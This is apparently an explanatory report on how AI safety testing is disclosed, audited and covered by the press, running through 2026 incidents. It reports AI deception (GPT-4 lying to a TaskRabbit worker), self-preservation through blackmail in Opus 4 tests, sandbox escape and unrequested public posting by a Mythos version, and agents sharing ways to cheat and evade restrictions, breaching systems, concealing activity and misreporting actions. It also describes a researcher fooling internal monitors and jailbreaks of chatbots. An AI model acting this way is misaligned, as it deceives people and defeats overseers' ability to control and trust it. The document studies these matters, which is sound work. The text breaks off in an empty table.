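Small differences between models are harder to interpret. Gray Swan's lowest reward hacking rate, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, came from 25 scenarios. One hack in 25 runs would be 4%, so Gray Swan must have run scenarios more than once. The number of runs determines how confident readers can be that Astra hacks less often than Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 4.1%.

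Gray Swan funds these public tests itself, has a policy on conflicts of interest, and lets others reuse the results. But it sells private testing to AI developers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises the company as trusted by every major frontier lab and names Anthropic and OpenAI among its users. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. These ties give readers a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere when Gray Swan ranks OpenAI first, though they don't show that the results are biased. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection despite the company's partnership with Gray Swan.

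The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had no such ties when it covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. It published the results in November. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose these four widely used chatbots. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and mass casualties, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid.

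All four chatbots' safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO withheld its methods and did not identify the individual chatbots in its detailed findings.

Because the tests were covert, the developers could not make special arrangements for them. The investigators also had to get past all the protections an ordinary customer would face, whereas OpenAI's jailbreak tests covered only the model's own refusals. GAO could therefore check whether the protections worked together.

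Anthropic responded, and GAO agreed, that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. The results don't measure how often the safeguards fail, but they are enough to refute a claim that these products' safeguards reliably stop skilled people.

The chatbots' contribution is less clear. The investigators produced attack plans by combining the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. When OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from, GAO referred to additional information in its methodology. After research, surveillance and consultations with experts, GAO judged the plans largely viable, but said a real attack's success would depend on more than the information the chatbots had supplied. To isolate the chatbots' contribution, a tester would have to compare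 these plans with plans by similar people who had no chatbot.

### What evaluation reports leave out about the testers

Earlier reports had usually lacked disclosures like METR's note on its agreement with OpenAI. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025 and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine points, including the testers' identity, their access to the model and the integrity of the process. Thirteen of the reports came from developers and seven from the independent testers METR, AISI and Apollo Research.

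Scores were lowest for integrity, which covers how a company chose its testers, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest. Only three reports, all from developers, gave any such information, and even those mostly described contracts with the people who provided human baselines. The seven reports by outside testers all scored zero for integrity.

Only seven of the 20 reports specified what access and resources the testers had, such as computing power or time. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a model lacked an ability or the testers ran out of time to find it. Twelve reports described the testers' expertise, but only three described their background. No report explained what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

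Staufer and colleagues used a coarse three-point scale to score how much the reports disclosed, and did not judge the quality of the testing. Testers may have had little guidance on what to disclose, since only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies in a parallel survey called for reporting on access and resources. In interviews, experts said that other evaluators used these reports more than policymakers did, which limits the reports' value for accountability even when the testing is good.

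### The case for auditing the whole company

METR's test of Sol also raised the question of whether later models might learn to hide misbehaviour, which better disclosure about the test could not answer. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and METR took some comfort from this because OpenAI had caught it. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra showed fewer signs of misbehaviour and that its reasoning was harder to monitor. METR considered it impossible for a traditional pre-release test to check whether a model is avoiding detection, because the check requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

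*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) made a broader case for giving outsiders such access. It argued that public disclosure can't be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public information also rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A better system card could describe the conditions, but readers couldn't confirm from the card alone that nothing was missing.

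One proposal is to adapt financial auditing, in which independent experts examine confidential records and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. An AI auditor would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover security, decision-making and the use of AI inside the company as well as individual models, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The auditor would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held.

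Audits could offer four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, a time-limited examination of a particular system. At level 2, auditors get more internal information and a view of the whole company, so they rely less on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

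The public has to trust an auditor's judgement instead of checking the evidence, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal. The proposal includes mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

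METR's reviews of Anthropic resemble a small version of such an audit. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as received and one that accounted for planned changes. Even with those changes, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected, for example, that a survey on how people used the model offered little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

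A larger project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR said that, except where noted, it had not redacted anything else important to its conclusions.

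According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which are comparable to the reasoning that current models need to write out on hard tasks. METR thinks periodic reviews of a company are much more promising for assessing such risks than assessments tied to a single release.

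### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to put outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same pledge. Anthropic first chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that it already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

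On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

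Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. This is a clear improvement on METR's June agreement with OpenAI, which would have let OpenAI block some conclusions. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

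Other evaluators have less freedom. METR is the only one on the highest of Anthropic's three levels. Those on the middle level can publish without permission, but those on the lowest, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval. Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October.

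Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

By mid-October, OpenAI had made less progress on its pledge. It was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and promised details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 22 October, METR published the results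 of a three-week project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The project gave outsiders access to internal systems, but only for those three weeks.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also have legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. METR does not need Anthropic's money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it depends on Anthropic for continued access unless a law requires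 audits.

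## How accurately does the press report what system cards say?

Most people who hear about a safety test have read a news story or just its headline, not the system card or METR's review of it. A test result means little without its conditions: what the testers told the model to do, which version they used, how much they helped it and what other options it had. The three findings below are among the most widely repeated from any system card. Reporters mostly described the behaviour correctly but left out some of the conditions. In the oldest case, the developer itself had left out the most important conditions.

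### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In March 2023, OpenAI described in five short steps how GPT-4 had dealt with a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. A thread on Physics Forums, *Is AI Training Itself a Recipe for Errors?*, quotes the passage. The model messages the worker to ask for help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asks whether the model is a robot. "When prompted to reason out loud", the model reasons that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It claims to have a vision impairment, and the worker provides the results.

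Cox's Vice story, *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human*, was careful in several ways. He warned that some details were unclear because OpenAI had published only the outline. He noted that the testers, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had used a different version from the one OpenAI released. He also reported that they had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. But he left out that they had prompted the model to reason out loud. Futurism made a worse mistake in the opposite direction by presenting the model's reasoning as an instruction it had received, which made the lie seem to be the testers' idea.

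The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published a log of the run, *The TaskRabbit example*, which differs from OpenAI's summary in important ways. In its prompt, ARC told the model to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. ARC also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text. The worker opened the account in about 15 minutes and did not ask about robots.

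When the model tried to log in to the new account, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating the problem to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that proposal with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, got one answer, met another CAPTCHA and returned to the chat. Before it could send the new puzzle, the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model denied it, though nobody had told it to lie. It then sent the puzzle, got an answer, and left the worker a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time it returned. The researcher ended the test there.

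Vice's headline has the order wrong, since the worker had accepted and finished the job before the model lied. Cox could not have known this from OpenAI's five steps, which end when the worker provides the results. He asked ARC's head, Paul Christiano, for comment and got no immediate reply. ARC says it used human help to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That is a reasonable explanation, but the help makes the run poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone. The run still supports a narrower finding, that a model pursuing a task could choose to deceive a person without being told to.

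The fuller account never became as widely known as the original story. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist (not the Mitchell who proposed model cards), reconstructed the test from ARC's first report and pointed out how much humans had helped. A blog post, *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, follows her work to the log and notes that ARC's report had mentioned the researcher's role at the browser only in a note that appeared when a reader hovered over the text. The post also quotes Gary Rivlin's later book *AI Valley*, which repeats that GPT-4 hired a human and lied but doesn't mention the help. A TIME passage quoted in the post did include the researcher's hint.

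### Claude Opus 4 and the fictional engineer

Anthropic described the test conditions in much more detail in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing the model's values, Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

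Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic reported that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% blackmail rate therefore applies only to one contrived scenario. It doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail anyone in actual use, or even in a similar office scenario with more options.

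TechCrunch said in its headline that the model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline, which sounds like something that happens at Anthropic. The article itself gave the rate and explained that Anthropic had designed the test to make blackmail a last resort. The BBC also mentioned this restriction only in the text of its article. Someone who read either article to the end would have understood the test fairly well.

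The headlines also tied the behaviour to Claude, because Anthropic had looked for it and published the result. A month later, Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail about as often as Opus 4 did. Reporters in May could not have known that, but they could have asked whether anyone had run the same test on a competitor's model.

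### Claude Mythos Preview and the sandbox

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card of nearly 250 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners for defensive security work. On page 55, Anthropic describes a test in which a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from its sandbox and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its success on several public but hard-to-find websites.

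Anthropic explained in a footnote that the sandbox was separate from the system running the model. The model did not show that it could reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, the trained numbers it would need to run independently of the company. Anthropic concluded that the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment".

The headline of a Business Insider story from the same day, *Anthropic says its latest AI model is too powerful for public release* (Griffiths, 2026), continued "and that it broke containment during testing". The footnote contradicts that claim as most readers would understand it. According to News Trends, which relayed the story under the even more alarming headline *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test*, the article itself did report that the model had followed instructions encouraging it to break out.

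The next day, Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) listed the incident under the label "Hack + brag". The item doesn't mention that the model was told to escape or that it was an earlier version, so a reader would naturally assume that the model had decided to leave on its own. Another item, about the model hiding a forbidden shortcut, includes the rate Anthropic gave, under 0.001% of interactions, but omits that Anthropic found no clear case in the final version.

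Landymore, in *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, was openly suspicious of Anthropic and more accurate than Axios. His story for Futurism, the outlet that had misread the GPT-4 passage, reported that an earlier version of the model had been told to escape and that only the public posting was unrequested. He also quoted a footnote saying that the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. He left out the preceding footnote, about the weights.

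### What the coverage brought to light

On a generous reading, such stories are useful even after every condition is taken into account. The public learned from them that a model told to escape a supposedly secure environment had done so, and had then done something it wasn't asked to do. Almost nobody would have read page 55 of the system card without them.

But coverage of a vivid incident can leave out a more important admission. Anthropic disclosed in the same chapter that it had not known how risky earlier versions were when it first let staff use them. It had introduced a 24-hour alignment check for Mythos before wide internal use, but the check missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only as staff worked with the model. Neither Axios nor Futurism mentioned this, although an accountability reporter might pursue a failed internal check. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) made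 a similar complaint in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, arguing that the headlines had concentrated on hacking when policymakers should have been looking at the risk of losing control of such systems.

The less generous reading is that the press was repeating a company's claims about how powerful its product is. A headline that begins "Anthropic says" is accurate if Anthropic said it, even if the claim is false. Chan gives an older example from Ars Technica, which announced Claude 3 as "claimed to have 'near-human' abilities". Writing "claimed" protects the reporter but doesn't help readers judge whether the claim is true.

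Research on AI coverage supports this concern, though the best-known study predates system cards for frontier models. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford examined British news about AI from the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements and initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures describe who set the agenda but don't measure the articles' accuracy.

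### Was the Mythos card marketing?

Landymore suggested that Anthropic's restraint could be either responsible development or "an expertly-executed hype maneuver". Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released* noted that in 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI, that company judged GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year. Other sceptics suspected that Anthropic was building excitement for a model it wasn't ready to sell, ahead of an expected stock market listing. Anthropic stated in the card that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model, so outsiders have no rule to check the decision against.

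The card also reports a result that is easy to oversell. Anthropic tested whether Mythos could turn known flaws in an old version of Firefox into working attacks, and it fully succeeded 72% of the time. But the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. With those two flaws removed, full success fell to 4.4%. The sentence on this result in Rob Wiblin's summary, *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, gives the 72% figure but mentions neither the missing defences nor the reliance on two flaws. Wiblin's account of the separate sandbox test does mention that Mythos was instructed to escape.

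Some evidence counts against the charge. The card includes much that a marketing department would have cut. Besides the failed internal check, Anthropic reported that in outside tests the model did not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic also did not choose when the publicity began, because a leak exposed the model in March, when Fortune (2026) quoted a draft announcement. However, Anthropic had written superlatives before the leak, since the draft called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed".

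Independent results are more direct evidence of whether the claims were true. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded in expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* cited this finding and judged the danger real "if more bounded than the company has implied".

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence two months after the launch. It distinguished finding flaws in software from turning a known flaw into an attack, two skills that much of the argument had conflated. For the second skill, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the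 gap is less certain than the central estimates suggest. Some people who had seen no difference between the models had been looking at results for an early version of Mythos.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos outperformed earlier tools.

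In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This is strong evidence that such abilities are real and not just press-release claims, but it is little evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because the three models included Opus 4.7 and a later Mythos model.

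On this evidence, Anthropic's claim about attacks largely holds up, but its claim about finding flaws is unproven. The card may still have worked as marketing, because true claims can also sell products. Reporters could more usefully ask which of the company's claims someone else had checked, though in April there were only partial answers.

### The pressures on reporters

Some of the conditions were lost because reporters had little time to read the card. Business Insider published on the day it came out and Axios on the day after. Reading the whole document at two minutes a page would take about eight hours. A reporter could find the sandbox incident quickly because Anthropic had put it near the start of the alignment chapter. The developer's choice of highlights therefore shapes the coverage even when reporters try to be independent.

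An embargo can give reporters more time. The company shares the system card early with selected reporters, who agree not to publish before a set hour. They can then read it properly and, if the terms allow, consult outside experts. But the company chooses who gets early access, and a reporter who has annoyed it may worry about being left out next time.

Access also gives reporters information that isn't in the system card. Axios interviewed Anthropic's Logan Graham and had a source who described OpenAI's plan to restrict a similar model. Reporters who depend on such contacts may plausibly soften their stories, but the omissions in the Axios list made Anthropic's model look more alarming, and haste is at least as good an explanation for them.

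Health reporting offers better evidence on where exaggeration starts. A 2014 *BMJ* study by Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. This is a correlation, and it may not apply to AI companies, but it fits the TaskRabbit case, in which the most misleading omissions were in OpenAI's own summary.

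Publishers also do business with the companies their reporters cover. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider and Politico, signed a broader deal that December. OpenAI has helped pay for Axios to open local newsrooms. The New York Times has a different conflict, because it sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles. These arrangements are public, but their effect on safety reporting is undocumented, and none is evident in the Mythos stories. Axios and Business Insider both had ties to OpenAI, yet one left the instruction to escape out of its story about OpenAI's competitor and the other included it.

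Philanthropists pay for some AI reporting too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms and publishes Transformer, has taken money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. Vox tells readers that one backer of its Future Perfect section gets its money largely from an early investor in Anthropic, and that the backer has no editorial input. Critics suspect that such funding tilts coverage towards catastrophic risks. The funding clearly increases the amount of reporting on those risks, since that is its purpose, but it is much harder to establish whether it changes what a given story concludes. Investigations that take months may not happen without this funding.

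### How specialist newsletters read a card

Specialist writers have more space and usually start from different questions. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* also tells the sandwich story, but immediately explains that researchers had asked the model to break out to double-check the container's security. With that explanation, readers can see that the apparent rebellion was a test with a worrying result. A forum post titled *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces Anthropic's passage with its footnotes, including the one about the weights. A commenter who had also read the card listed findings the post had left out, such as the model's preference for hard tasks.

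Selective quotation remains a problem. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a list compiled by another forum user, warns that it overrepresents the document's concerning passages. Few news stories include a similar warning, though it would apply to most of them.

In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic's tests would have caught a dangerous model. He thought they would to some extent, because a model would struggle to disguise a severe problem across so many different tests. But he also thought a misaligned model could pass them all with a fairly simple strategy if it found one during training and nobody noticed. Reporters seldom raise this question in stories about the incidents, because it concerns what the tests could have missed. On the model's hacking abilities, though, Mowshowitz wrote that he was taking Anthropic's word. He reasoned that the company had demonstrated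 numerous bugs and enlisted the world's biggest technology firms, so a false claim would quickly backfire. Like a reporter, he was relying on trust, though as a specialist's, his may have been better informed.

His review also recounts an argument over Anthropic's description of Mythos as its "best-aligned" model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, objected that the company could truthfully claim only that Mythos had set new high scores on its alignment tests. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the company of training away warning signs and then celebrating their absence. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that the card had been fairly clear that the company's methods would not be enough for much more powerful systems. He added that his own early drafts had been blunter, and asked readers to tell him where else the card was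 misleading.

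## What has journalism revealed that system cards did not?

A system card describes one model at the time of its release, so even an accurate card can leave out much of what an outsider would want to know. A company has no occasion to write a card for a model it decides not to release. If a released model causes trouble later, readers have to wait for a revision or for the next model's card. The GPT-6.2 card has a chapter on OpenAI's internal use of the models, but companies also run experimental models that may never get a card. Cards give the company's reasons for a release but seldom record who inside the company disagreed. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 was a rare exception.

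In September 2026, OpenAI conceded that its disclosures of misbehaviour had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had put them in the system card for a new model. Reporters have filled some of the gaps, using evidence that ranges from company documents to accounts from unnamed sources.

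### Two earlier stories about OpenAI

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He was one of eight people known for concerns about AI safety who had recently left.

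OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He confirmed that its exit documents had contained a provision allowing this, but said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers to reclaim equity. A signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, but readers could compare the documents with his statement without relying on an unnamed source.

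The story also gave outsiders less reason to take a lack of public criticism from former staff as a sign that they had few complaints. Kokotajlo later described pressure on those who stayed. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what researchers could publish. This is one former employee's account, but a system card presumably needs the same kind of internal approval.

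The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It said some testers had less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI responded that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, since automation speeds up a fixed set of questions more than it speeds up an expert's search for unexpected behaviour. When o3 came out days later, METR gave the story some support by acknowledging that it had done its own evaluation in a relatively short time.

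OpenAI could have settled most of this dispute by stating in the o3 card how many days each group of testers had. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports of that period often left out such details.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The main source, OpenAI's head of safety systems Saachi Jain, spoke on the record. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

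GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But in tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported its actions. OpenAI had to weigh persistence, which customers want, against the risk that a persistent model will go beyond what it is allowed to do.

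Readers learned much less about this model than they would have from a system card. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name. OpenAI had published how often GPT-6 Astra looked for a way round an obstacle, but without comparable figures for its successor, nobody outside the company could tell whether the new model was slightly or much worse. News outlets differed on how often it misbehaved. Mint wrote that the model "occasionally" went ahead without permission, while The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* described it as having "frequently ignored instructions".

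The Journal revealed that OpenAI had decided to withhold a model, and its story is good evidence of that. The explanation for the decision came from OpenAI itself, so the story is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was.

### Agents on a German wiki

Reuters published a more adversarial story on 4 September. It reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers, and used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and avoid OpenAI's restrictions. The activity began in May. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* carries the Reuters text.

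Outside researchers deserve most of the credit for finding the activity. In late August, a group including Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd was searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts. About half of the users had names suggesting a connection to OpenAI. Server logs linked much of the activity to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. Each clue is weak alone, since anyone can choose a username, but together they made a strong case for a link to OpenAI.

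Two unnamed people also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Four said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen an internal investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also complained that it could not respond properly because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication.

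The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites in this way. It did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. This implies that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the story, but not for how long. The alleged resistance from lawyers is unconfirmed, and OpenAI denies it.

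OpenAI had a reasonable basis for treating the wiki differently from the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (The Next Web) points out that the attack had security consequences for another company, while the wiki posts looked to OpenAI more like a research finding. But the posts were on somebody else's website, where a moderator had been deleting pages in June while the agents made backups. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

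### Who spoke first about the incidents of 2026

Reporters did not uncover most of the year's incidents by themselves. Hugging Face announced the attack on it before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches itself. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a May test, and Google confirmed this in September.

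| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its agents later in July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
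| Misbehaviour by Meta's AI | Months before disclosure | By mid-September | Meta |
| OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in an offline training run reaches the internet | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | May | September | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it |
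| OpenAI model gets into the Australian Medicare portal | Date not reported | By late September | First source not reported |

The victim of the Hugging Face attack spoke within days, while the public waited about four months to learn about the Gemini incident. But the longest delay in the table, eleven months, was for an incident that OpenAI eventually chose to disclose, so a company that reports its own incidents may still report them very late. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as also having reported incidents months after they happened.

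OpenAI was much quicker in late September. Its monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after the agent got around its restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI told the public within five days. If it had waited for the next system card, the public would not have heard about the incident until November.

Outsiders continued to find incidents. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. On 1 October, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites and concealed their activity.

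The Australian case shows how easily reports omit basic facts as a story spreads. Rai and The Free Press Journal both mention in passing that an OpenAI model got into an Australian health database, without giving a date or identifying who first disclosed it. Readers could not learn from either article how quickly OpenAI had told the Australian authorities.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting incidents

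When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki posts, it argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training and testing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that the company distinguished incidents from what it called "misalignment properties of our models". A system card mainly covers such properties, such as how often a model breaks a rule in a set of tests. An incident report describes what a model did on one occasion, including any effect on people outside the company.

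OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. Any employee can flag a possible incident, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They also decide whether OpenAI should disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out the three possible tracks:

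| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
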